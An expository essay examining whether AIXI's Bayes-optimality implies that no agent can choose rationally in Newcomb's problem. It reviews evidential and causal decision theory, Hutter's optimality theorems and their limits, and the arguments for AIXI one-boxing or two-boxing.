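# Whether AIXI's optimality means that no other agent can choose rationally in Newcomb's problem

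## Newcomb's problem, AIXI and the argument from optimality

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. In the problem, a being predicts people's choices and rewards them according to its predictions. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Philosophers have disagreed ever since about what someone facing this being should do.

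AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in the early 2000s. Nobody can build it, because no program can compute its choices exactly, but Hutter proved that in certain precise senses no agent does better. Many people who have considered how AIXI would act in Newcomb's problem nevertheless expect it to get the smaller sum. One could argue that if the best possible agent does badly here, perhaps every agent must, and perhaps nobody can choose rationally in such a situation.

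### The two boxes

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds 1,000 dollars. The other is opaque and holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Beforehand, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast. The contents of both boxes are already fixed when the agent chooses.

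| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-boxing | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

This version tidies up Nozick's original. According to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), Nozick made both boxes opaque and gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy, asking the reader only to have "enormous confidence" in it. The paper uses 90 per cent in its calculations, but 99 per cent works just as well and makes the contrast sharper.

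The predictor does not have to be superhuman. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, imagines a philosopher who has put the puzzle to generations of students and has become good at guessing what the next one will answer. A decision is a Newcomb-type problem whenever the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's choice as well as on the choice itself. Hoang also mentions voting as a related case, with the same conflict between reasons. A single vote takes time and almost never changes a result, so a selfish voter has a reason to stay at home, much as the agent in Newcomb's problem has a reason to take the extra 1,000 dollars. But if she votes, that is a sign that people who think as she does will vote too, and together they may decide the election.

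Many people find two-boxing hard to resist because its figure is exactly 1,000 larger in each column of the table. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates, meaning it does better whatever the state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents the problem as a clash between the principle of dominance and the principle of maximising expected utility, under which an agent weighs each outcome by its probability and picks the act with the best average.

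But dominance reasoning can fail when the agent's act affects the probabilities of the states. A student might argue that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that in either case she will have had a nicer week if she has not studied. Her argument is bad because studying changes her chance of passing. To rule out such arguments, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires that the states in a decision table be independent of the acts. In Newcomb's problem, the content of the opaque box is causally independent of the agent's act, since picking up the transparent box cannot empty the opaque one, but it is not probabilistically independent, since nearly everyone who takes both boxes finds the opaque one empty. The two main schools of decision theory disagree about which kind of independence matters.

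### The two calculations

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent judges an act by the outcomes to be expected given that it does the act. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Then

$$E(\text{one-boxing}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

$$E(\text{two-boxing}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

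One-boxing wins by 979,000 dollars.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an act by what it would cause. Neither act causes anything to happen inside the opaque box, so the agent uses a single probability that the box is full, whichever act it is considering. Call that probability $x$:

$$E(\text{one-boxing}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,x$$

$$E(\text{two-boxing}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,x + 1{,}000$$

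Two-boxing is better by 1,000 dollars for every value of $x$, so an agent takes both boxes whether it is nearly certain that the opaque box is empty or nearly certain that it is full. The comparison does not depend on the predictor's accuracy.

EDT and CDT disagree about which probabilities to use, not about the arithmetic, and the same disagreement arises in cases without a predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two "psychological twins" in a game where each player gains by acting uncooperatively, whatever the other does. One twin's cooperation is good evidence that the other cooperates, but does not cause it. In the encyclopedia's terms, cooperating is auspicious but not efficacious. EDT evaluates acts by how auspicious they are, and CDT by how efficacious they are.

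How good does the predictor have to be before an EDT agent one-boxes? Write $a$ for its accuracy. One-boxing has the higher expectation when

$$1{,}000{,}000\,a > 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-a) + 1{,}000,$$

which simplifies to $a > 0.5005$. A predictor barely better than a coin is enough, because the prize in the opaque box is a thousand times the sure sum.

The predictor's accuracy has to hold for one-boxers and two-boxers separately. If 99 per cent of players one-box, a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody is right 99 per cent of the time. But it fills the opaque box for every player, so an EDT agent who knew this would take both boxes.

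Hoang works out a version that makes the dependence explicit. The agent gives itself a probability $p$ of one-boxing. The predictor, who has all of the agent's information and possibly more, arrives at a probability $\omega$ of its own and fills the opaque box with that probability. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of $\omega$ from the agent's point of view, a measure of how far the agent expects the extra information to move the forecast. With $r$ for the sure sum and $R$ for the large one, Hoang proves that one-boxing has at least as high a conditional expectation as two-boxing exactly when

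$$\frac{r}{R} \le \frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

If the predictor knows nothing that the agent does not, $\sigma^2$ is zero, and even an agent that reasons by conditional expectations takes both boxes. With the usual payoffs, the right-hand side needs to reach only 0.001 for such an agent to take one box. If the agent gives itself an even chance of one-boxing, this again corresponds to a predictor accuracy of 0.5005.

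### How AIXI chooses an action

In these calculations the agent simply has its probabilities. AIXI has to get them from experience, and Hutter's definition specifies how.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and an environment that interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent performs an action, and the environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, after every possible history. An environment is a function that gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the latest action. The paper models both as computers that write to each other on shared tapes and do their own calculations on private tapes that the other cannot read.

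If the agent knew its environment, it could calculate the best policy, and Hutter calls this part unremarkable. Because AIXI does not know its environment, it starts with every program that could be producing its percepts and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A 10-bit program, for example, gets a weight of 1/1,024. This weighting, called the universal prior, comes from the theory of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. As the history grows, AIXI discards every program whose output disagrees with what has happened. For each action open to it, it considers what the remaining programs would send back, what it would do next in each case, and so on to the end of its lifetime. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

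Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts all of this into one line, which is easier to follow when it is split in two:

$$W(e_1 \dots e_m \mid a_1 \dots a_m) = \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m]\; W(e_1 \dots e_m \mid a_1 \dots a_m)$$

The first line gives the weights and the second the choice.

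- $q$ is a program, $\ell(q)$ its length in bits, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ its weight.
- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. $U(q, a_1 \dots a_m)$ is the string of percepts that $q$ puts out in response to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$.
- $a_i$ is the action of cycle $i$, $e_i$ the percept that follows it, and $r_i$ the reward contained in that percept. The present cycle is $k$ and the last one is $m$.
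- $W$ is the total weight of all programs that would answer a given series of actions with a given series of percepts. Since the series includes the percepts already received, programs that got the past wrong drop out here.
- The square bracket contains the reward still to come.
- Each sum over an $e$ in the second line averages over the percepts that might arrive in a cycle, and each $\max$ picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent acts, sees the result, and acts again.
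- $\arg\max$ returns the best action itself, where $\max$ would return its value.

Suppose that AIXI has one cycle left and that only two programs still fit its history, one of 10 bits and one of 13. If the shorter program is the true one, the left-hand lever pays 1 and the right-hand lever pays nothing. If the longer one is true, the left-hand lever pays nothing and the right-hand lever pays 5. AIXI gives the shorter program 8 times the weight of the longer one, so the left-hand lever has an expected reward of 8/9 and the right-hand lever 5/9. AIXI therefore pulls the left-hand lever. If the right-hand lever had paid 10, AIXI would have pulled it instead, even though it pays only if the less likely program is true.

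When more cycles remain, AIXI also has a reason to explore. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, explains that AIXI needs no separate instruction to do so, because an action that brings useful information raises the reward it can expect later.

### The argument in five premises

The following argument is reconstructed from claims that people make, mostly in separate places and for other purposes. Nobody appears to have defended it as a whole.

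1. No policy has higher expected reward under the universal prior than AIXI's.
2. Newcomb's problem is among the environments that this theorem covers.
3. In Newcomb's problem AIXI two-boxes and gets 1,000 dollars.
4. So no agent can do better on that problem.
5. Where no agent can do better than one that fails, no agent can choose rationally.

From these it would follow that no agent can choose rationally in Newcomb's problem.

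Premise 1 is a mathematical result. Genewein and colleagues carefully state that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, but that AIXI does not collect the highest reward in every individual environment. In a 2003 article, Hutter describes AIXI more loosely as "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", and a reader who saw only that phrase could easily take it for a guarantee about each problem separately. Premise 4 requires a guarantee of that kind, which Premise 1 does not provide.

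Support for premise 2 comes from claims about how widely the theory applies. Hutter wrote in 2003 that "most, if not all" environments fit the theory's format. Genewein and colleagues go further, writing that if a Turing machine can simulate every physical process with finite resources, AIXI's optimality extends to all physically realisable environments, including those that contain biological intelligences. A psychologist who studies people and fills boxes is a biological intelligence, so her laboratory would seem to be one of these environments. But according to Hoang, Hutter's framework does not allow the reward AIXI can expect from an action to depend on how likely AIXI was to take it, and a predictor's payouts depend on just that sort of information.

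Premise 3 is an expectation about what AIXI's formula would yield. People who have tried to work this out disagree, and some expect AIXI to one-box.

Premise 5 is the strangest of the five because it is unclear what AIXI "fails" to achieve when it gets 1,000 dollars. If it fails to get the million that one-boxers collect, then some agents do better than AIXI, and premise 4 is false. If it fails only to get a million that no agent could have collected, then it took the most on offer, which is normally a clear example of rational choice. Keeping premise 5 requires a standard of rationality that an agent can violate while doing as well as any agent could.

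Such a standard is not absurd, and something like it is plausible in a problem that Hoang constructs. There are $n$ boxes, and a predictor who shares the agent's information puts the only prize in the first box that the agent has a probability of at most $1/n$ of choosing. The agent can work out where the prize is, but unless it is completely certain what it will do, it must still expect, with probability at least $1 - 1/n$, to pick an empty box. No way of making decisions escapes this, because the predictor places the prize according to the agent's own choice probabilities. Someone might reasonably say that rational choice is impossible there. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, gives a large reward to one kind of predictable agent, and an agent needs only to be of that kind to get it.

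A person might conclude from the argument that no rival of AIXI can earn more than 1,000 dollars in Newcomb's problem, or that no rival's choice there can be rational. These conclusions are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. If no rival could earn more than 1,000 dollars, one that secured the 1,000 might still have chosen rationally. And a defender of CDT can grant that one-boxers end up richer but still call their choice irrational, on the ground that each of them would have had 1,000 dollars more by taking both boxes.

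The claim about money looks easier to refute. A program that always takes only the opaque box will get the million 99 times in 100 against a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time. If that program faces the same problem as AIXI, another agent can earn more than AIXI, whatever the theorem establishes about averages. The program's winnings would refute the claim about reasons only if winning is evidence of having chosen well, which is part of what EDT and CDT disagree about.

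## What the optimality theorems say about AIXI

Hutter and other researchers have defined several properties called "optimality". Each supports a different conclusion about other agents, and AIXI has only some of these properties.

### Averages and single environments

All the definitions build on the value of a policy in an environment, which is the reward that an agent following the policy can expect to collect there. Hutter's formula for AIXI adds up the rewards of a fixed lifetime. Later work usually counts distant rewards for less than near ones, and scales the total so that it lies between 0 and 1. Write $V_\nu^\pi$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, and $w(\nu)$ for the weight of $\nu$ under the universal prior. A policy is Bayes-optimal if no other policy achieves a higher weighted average

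$$V_\xi^\pi = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\, V_\nu^\pi,$$

and if the same holds after every history, with the weights adjusted to what has happened so far. The symbol $\xi$ stands for the mixture of all the environments.

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by construction. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) define AIXI as a policy that is optimal in the mixture. They note that more than one policy can meet this definition because two actions may tie.

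A simple example shows how little AIXI's optimality implies about any single environment. An agent chooses once between left and right, and only two environments are possible. Environment A has weight 0.6 and gives a reward of 1 for going left. Environment B has weight 0.4 and gives a reward of 1 for going right. In each environment, the other choice gives no reward.

| Policy | Value in A (weight 0.6) | Value in B (weight 0.4) | Weighted average |
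| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The Bayes-optimal agent goes left and expects 0.6. If B is the true environment, going left earns 0, while an agent that always goes right earns 1. The theorem still holds, since that agent averages only 0.4.

Bayes-optimality gives this guarantee:

$$\text{for every } \pi:\quad \sum_\nu w(\nu)\, V_\nu^{\text{AIXI}} \ge \sum_\nu w(\nu)\, V_\nu^{\pi}$$

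The argument about Newcomb's problem needs a different one:

$$\text{for every } \pi \text{ and every } \nu:\quad V_\nu^{\text{AIXI}} \ge V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Neither A nor B contains a predictor, so premise 4 does not follow from premise 1, regardless of how Newcomb's problem turns out.

No policy could satisfy the guarantee about each environment. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, repeats an example from Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI that shows why. In one environment, the first of two actions leads to reward 0 forever and the second to reward 1 forever. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. Whatever an agent does first, it does as badly as possible in one of the two environments, and an agent that starts with the other action does better there. This applies to every agent, including AIXI.

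Bayes-optimality does limit how far a rival can beat AIXI in a single environment $\mu$, but the limit is usually too loose to be of use. AIXI has to make up for the rival's lead in $\mu$, multiplied by the weight of $\mu$, in the remaining environments, whose total weight is at most $1 - w(\mu)$. Therefore

$$V_\mu^{\pi} - V_\mu^{\text{AIXI}} \le \frac{1 - w(\mu)}{w(\mu)}.$$

For environment A the limit is 2/3. For B it is 1.5, which rules out nothing, because two values cannot differ by more than 1. An environment with a weight of 1/1,024 has a limit of 1,023. The limit starts to matter only if AIXI's experience has made most of the alternatives improbable. Once the true environment has a weight of 0.99, no other agent in AIXI's position can outperform it by more than about 0.01. But AIXI may never gather the experience needed to raise the weight that high.

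### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, so any policy that does better than AIXI in one environment must do worse in another.

Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from other agents. In the left-right example, always going right and tossing a coin are also Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

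Leike and Hutter argue by contradiction. Suppose that a rival does at least as well as a given policy in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then differ, so there is some history after which the first policy takes an action $a$ and the rival takes another. Now consider an environment that produces exactly the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle if the next action is $a$, and 0 in every later cycle otherwise. The first policy beats the rival here, which contradicts the supposition. Every policy has such an environment against any rival that differs from it, and Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". The environment is computable even if the policy is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

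An agent that always presses the same button is therefore Pareto optimal in exactly the sense that AIXI is. Any rival must do worse than AIXI in some environment, but AIXI must also do worse than the button-presser in some environment.

### The intelligence score and the choice of machine

A policy is *balanced* Pareto optimal if, against every rival $\tilde\pi$,

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\left(V_\nu^{\pi} - V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}\right) \ge 0.$$

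In words, its gains over the rival, weighted by the prior, are at least as large as its losses. Despite the name, this is a condition on averages. Moving the rival's terms to the other side gives the inequality for Bayes-optimality.

Hutter and the computer scientist Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they measured it by the same average, $V_\xi^\pi$, now known as the Legg-Hutter intelligence score. AIXI has the highest possible score. But Leike shows that having the highest score is equivalent to being balanced Pareto optimal and to being Bayes-optimal, so these are not three separate achievements. The score is also not an independent test of AIXI, because it uses the same weights that AIXI uses to choose its actions.

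Those weights depend on which universal Turing machine runs the programs. The choice hardly matters for prediction alone, because any universal machine can simulate another using an interpreter of fixed length, so changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors to Solomonoff's method. Leike and Hutter show that no such guarantee holds for AIXI.

One of their constructions uses an environment in which the original AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever, while any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. The construction gives this environment a weight of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 among all computable environments in proportion to their old weights. The result is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight. Under the new weights, the original AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy with a different first action scores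 at least 0.99.

An AIXI that used the new weights would take a different first action. Each universal prior defines its own version of AIXI, which is the most intelligent agent by that prior's weights. Leike and Hutter also prove that the same agent can score arbitrarily close to the minimum by other weights. Conversely, any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum for some universal prior.

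With a fixed lifetime, the choice of machine can make all policies equally good. Suppose the agent has two actions and lives for $m$ cycles. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a key and flips the agent's action in every cycle where the key has a 1. All keys have equal weight, so for every program that rewards one series of actions, each other series is rewarded by a copy of equal weight. The agent's expected reward is therefore the same whatever it does, so every policy is Bayes-optimal. Leike and Hutter call the resulting prior the indifference prior.

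### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy they choose, as long as the policy earns a little reward. They construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They then give this environment most of the weight in the prior.

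AIXI cannot discover that the threat is empty while it follows the policy. The threatening environment and the ordinary mixture then produce the same percepts with the same probabilities, so experience never changes their relative weights. Let the ordinary mixture have weight $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ and the threatening environment the rest. If AIXI departs from the policy, it can expect at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, because it gets nothing in the threatening environment and no value exceeds 1. If it conforms, it expects the policy's value in the ordinary mixture. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it will conform as long as that value is more than 0.01.

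Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and the chosen policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior will also get only a third of the bits right, so it will keep doing worse indefinitely than an agent that guesses by tossing a coin. AIXI is still Bayes-optimal under its prior.

One objection is that nobody would use such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind it are unnatural, and they suggest that their results could guide a search for natural ones. Hutter had earlier suggested requiring that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each imitate the other with a short interpreter, but someone would still have to choose the reference machine. The requirement also may not exclude the dogmatic machine. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that machine needs just 7 extra bits to imitate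 the original one. In the other direction, the interpreter has to contain the policy, but it may still be short if the policy is simple.

### Guarantees for the long run

Asymptotic optimality would be of more use to the argument, because it concerns each environment separately. Let $h_t$ be the agent's history up to cycle $t$, and let $V_\mu^*(h_t)$ be the highest value that any policy could achieve in environment $\mu$ from that point on. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish two versions. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

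$$V_\mu^*(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all cycles so far tends to zero. Such an agent may keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up tends to zero.

If AIXI had the strong property, then in every computable environment there would be a time after which no rival in AIXI's place could do noticeably better. This would still guarantee nothing about a single game, since the definition doesn't restrict any finite number of cycles. But it would make it much harder for a rival to stay ahead of AIXI in a long series of games.

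A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its value approaches the best possible value in each of them. Roughly, Hutter's theorem is that an agent that is Bayes-optimal for a class will be self-optimising whenever the class allows it. Leike calls the theorem "a source of great confusion" and stresses its demanding condition that there must be policies that can approach the best value from the history the Bayes-optimal agent has actually produced, not just from their own histories.

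Some classes meet the condition, such as the class of worlds with finitely many states in which an agent can always get back to where it was, provided that the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Such an agent can explore everything again from scratch at any time without giving up much, because doing so takes up a shrinking share of the future it cares about. The class of all computable environments does not meet the condition, because it contains pairs like Hutter's, in which an agent can lose everything through one wrong step. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) introduces AIXI as "Pareto-optimal and self-optimising", but every policy is Pareto optimal, and the theorem about self-optimisation does not apply to AIXI's own class.

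Hutter conjectured that AIXI was at least weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010. In Leike's version of the proof, an agent can either stay where it is and receive a reward of 1/2 in each cycle, or explore. If it explores, it receives no reward for a stretch of cycles and then returns to where it started. The later the agent starts exploring, the larger the share of its future this stretch takes up.

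AIXI must stop exploring at some point. If it explored infinitely often, the reward ahead of it would be smaller each time it set out, and would approach zero. AIXI learns to predict what its own policy will earn, so its expected reward on these occasions would also approach zero. But this environment is deterministic and always agrees with AIXI's experience, so the weight AIXI gives it never falls below its initial value $w$. Staying put is worth 1/2 in this environment, so AIXI can always expect at least $w/2$ from staying put, which contradicts its expected reward approaching zero.

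In a modified environment, exploring after that point leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle. AIXI never finds out, because its experience is the same as before, so it continues to earn 1/2 when it could earn 1. Orseau named this the "good enough effect". The proof works for any prior that gives every computable environment some weight. An agent with such a prior can also settle for a mediocre habit in repeated Newcomb games.

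Lattimore and Hutter then showed that no policy, AIXI included, is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment. Their proof starts with an environment in which pressing "up" pays 1/2 and pressing "down" pays 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down" presses. If a run covered a quarter of all the discounted reward still to come, for example, the policy's value would be at most 3/8 instead of 1/2. A second environment is identical until the policy has stopped making such runs. After that, one long run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy never makes that run, so its value stays at 1/2 or less, while an agent that always pressed "down" would have a value of at least 3/4.

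They also proved that no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. For any such policy, there is an environment that computes the policy's next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. This environment resembles a predictor, but it rewards only actions that differ from its prediction. The construction does not work against AIXI, because no program can compute AIXI's choices.

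Lattimore and Hutter's result about strong asymptotic optimality covers only policies that pick one definite action after each history. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces Inq, short for "inquisitive", an agent that falls outside the result because it chooses some of its actions at random. Inq usually does what AIXI would do, but with some probability it takes a step of an exploratory expedition, and this probability is higher the more Inq expects to learn. Exploration becomes rarer over time but never stops. For example, an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ in cycle $t$ will still explore infinitely often. If Inq does not become more and more far-sighted over time, it is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

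Inq's value therefore approaches 1, the best available, in Orseau's altered environment, where AIXI earns 1/2 per cycle forever. So Inq eventually does about twice as well as AIXI in a computable environment that contains no predictor. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves a similar guarantee, up to a small margin, for AIQI, an agent that learns without building a model of its environment. The guarantee requires that AIQI's initial assumptions give the truth some weight.

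An agent can meet a guarantee of this kind and still do terribly. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that an agent in a trap can count as optimal, because the best policy from inside the trap would do just as badly. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with others in its current position, which leaves out those that avoided the trap. It also gives the agent a reason to enter traps, since any of them might hide a great reward. Leike, who credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the formulation, concludes that where there are traps, an agent either gets caught in one or is not asymptotically optimal.

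### What Bayes-optimality does establish

Leike describes a problem in which AIXI's reluctance to explore is sensible. There are 100 equally likely environments, each with 101 levers. The first lever always gives a reward of 0.99. In each environment, a different one of the other levers gives a reward of 1, and the rest give nothing. The agent has 100 pulls.

A Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first lever every time and collects 99. In each of the 100 environments, some rival that happens to pull the right lever from the start collects 100, so the Bayes-optimal agent is not the best agent in any of them. It would still be odd to call its choice a failure, because an agent that searched for the better lever would need about 50 pulls to find it and would lose nearly 50 units of reward to gain 0.01 on each remaining pull.

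The theorem supports the claim that, relative to a given prior, an agent that outperforms AIXI in one environment has not made better use of their shared evidence. It has in effect bet on that environment. When weighted by the prior, its losses in other environments are at least as large as its gain in that one. In the left-right example, the agent that goes right in environment B is lucky. If it has the same prior and wants the same reward, it should go left.

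This is also why Hutter still treats AIXI as a standard for comparison after helping to prove most of the negative results. In their 2015 paper, he and Leike allow that AIXI "may still serve as a gold standard for AI", although they now consider the theory relative to the choice of machine. Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the upper end of a scale of intelligence, with every agent that anyone could build below it. They acknowledge that a more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on particular benchmarks, but claim that AIXI will overtake it as the range of tasks grows, if both have learned from the same data.

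They are also less troubled by the choice of machine than Leike is. They note that researchers often consider it irrelevant in the limit, because a fixed-length interpreter can translate between machines, but they grant that it may matter in practice. To address this, they propose training systems on a lot of data from the environments people care about. Orseau's result gives a reason to doubt that more data always helps, since an agent that chooses its own experience may never collect the data that would correct it. This is less of a problem for a system that learns from data supplied by others.

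Hutter wrote in 2005, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", but Leike's verdict is harsher. He replies that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or depends on a subjective choice of prior. This seems right as a description of the theorems, but Leike is objecting to how the prior's weights are chosen. Even if everyone agreed on a single natural prior, AIXI would still be optimal only on average under that prior.

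## What AIXI would choose in Newcomb's problem

Premise 3 of the argument from optimality is that AIXI two-boxes and gets $1,000. Hutter's formula does not mention boxes or predictors, so whether the premise is true depends on which programs would still fit AIXI's experience when it faces the two boxes, and how much weight they would have.

### Three classes of program

Suppose AIXI has one choice left, its reward is the number of dollars it gets, and it knows enough about the world to expect nothing outlandish in the opaque box. The programs that still fit its experience then fall into three classes. The first two are fixed-content programs: in one class the box is full whatever AIXI does, and in the other it is empty whatever AIXI does. The third class consists of action-determined programs, in which the box is full if AIXI one-boxes and empty if it two-boxes.

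| Class of program | Weight | Reward for one-boxing | Reward for two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box full | $w_1$ | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Box empty | $w_2$ | 0 | 1,000 |
| Action-determined | $w_3$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

If the weights are scaled so that they add up to 1, the expected rewards are

$$E(\text{one-boxing}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,(w_1 + w_3)$$

$$E(\text{two-boxing}) = 1{,}001{,}000\,w_1 + 1{,}000\,(w_2 + w_3) = 1{,}000{,}000\,w_1 + 1{,}000$$

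One-boxing therefore has the higher expected reward exactly when

$$w_3 > 0.001.$$

The threshold is the sure sum divided by the large one, however the remaining weight is split between full and empty boxes. The same ratio appears in Hoang's condition for a player who reasons by conditional expectations. If the predictor is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the threshold rises only to about 0.00102.

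There could also be a fourth class of programs, in which the predictor always gets AIXI wrong. Their weight counts against one-boxing, so AIXI would one-box only if $w_3$ exceeded it by more than 0.001. An AIXI that knew nothing about the predictor's record might give the two classes similar weights, and it would then two-box.

Because weights depend on length, the threshold translates into a number of bits. Suppose that only one fixed-content program and one action-determined program are left, and that the action-determined program is $k$ bits longer. Then

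$$w_3 = \frac{1}{1 + 2^k}.$$

For $k = 9$ this is 1/513, and one-boxing is ahead by about 949 dollars. For $k = 10$ it is 1/1,025, and two-boxing is ahead by about 24 dollars. AIXI therefore one-boxes if the action-determined program is 9 bits longer than its rival and two-boxes if it is 10 bits longer. If a full-box program and an empty-box program of equal length both remain, their combined weight is twice as large, and the limit for one-boxing drops to 8 bits. With a prize of a billion dollars, the limit for a single rival program would be 19 bits.

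AIXI can consider it 500 times more likely that its action makes no difference to the box than that it does, and still one-box. But this leaves only 9 bits to describe how the box comes to match the choice, which is barely more than one character of ordinary computer text.

### The case for two-boxing

People who have debated AIXI's choice online have defended three answers. One is that AIXI reasons like a CDT agent and takes both boxes.

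Hutter's environments are chronological, which means that their percepts never depend on later actions, and they receive each action as an input from outside. AIXI does not predict its own action. It runs every program consistent with its history so far, once with one-boxing as the input and once with two-boxing, and compares the results. If a program has the million already in the box, two-boxing yields 1,001,000. The formula does not exclude this result, even though a good predictor would have filled the box only for a one-boxer.

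The predictions succeed because AIXI's formula is a common cause of the predictor's forecast and AIXI's action. The formula determines the action, and the predictor has studied the formula. AIXI cannot consider this explanation, because no program in its prior can compute what the formula yields. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy described the general difficulty on the podcast AXRP (2021). An agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so it is more complex than any of them and "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space".

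Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call the separation of agent and environment "dualistic". They point out that without this separation, expected utility is harder to calculate and decision theorists divide into causal and evidential camps. AIXI avoids this difficulty by treating its own actions as coming from outside the world.

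That leaves AIXI with fixed-content and action-determined programs. Defenders of two-boxing expect the fixed-content programs to get much more weight. An experienced AIXI has seen many sealed containers whose contents did not depend on what anyone did later. A fixed-content program can apply the same physics to the opaque box, while an action-determined program must add an exception for one box and one action that explains nothing AIXI has seen so far. The more AIXI learns about ordinary objects, the more it should behave like a CDT agent.

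The predictor can reason in the same way. If AIXI worked out whether the opaque box was full or empty, it would take both boxes in either case. Two-boxing is therefore the only forecast that can be correct, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and AIXI gets 1,000 dollars.

The argument is weakest where it moves from fixed-content programs being simpler to their being decisive. To be decisive, they need more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. If action-determined programs had even 1 per cent, AIXI would one-box, and a forecast of one-boxing would come true. The reasoning about the predictor therefore assumes that the exception adds at least 10 bits to a program's length. This estimate is plausible for a program that describes the world as physics does, but nobody has derived it from the formula.

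### The case for one-boxing

Others reply that an AIXI that gave action-determined programs so little weight would not be facing Newcomb's problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents the problem as one in which the agent knows every aspect of the scenario, including the predictor's high accuracy. It would be unfair to withhold this knowledge from AIXI when every other player has it. If AIXI has strong evidence that the forecast matches the choice, it should expect the box to be full if it one-boxes and empty if it two-boxes. On this view, an AIXI whose $w_3$ is still below 0.001 has not seen enough evidence of the predictor's accuracy.

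AIXI considers the programs it needs for this. It sees the content of the opaque box only after acting, so a program in which the action determines that content can be chronological. It could not be if the box were transparent. There are several ways to write such a program. For example, it could leave the content undefined until AIXI acts, and then fill in whatever an accurate predictor would have put there.

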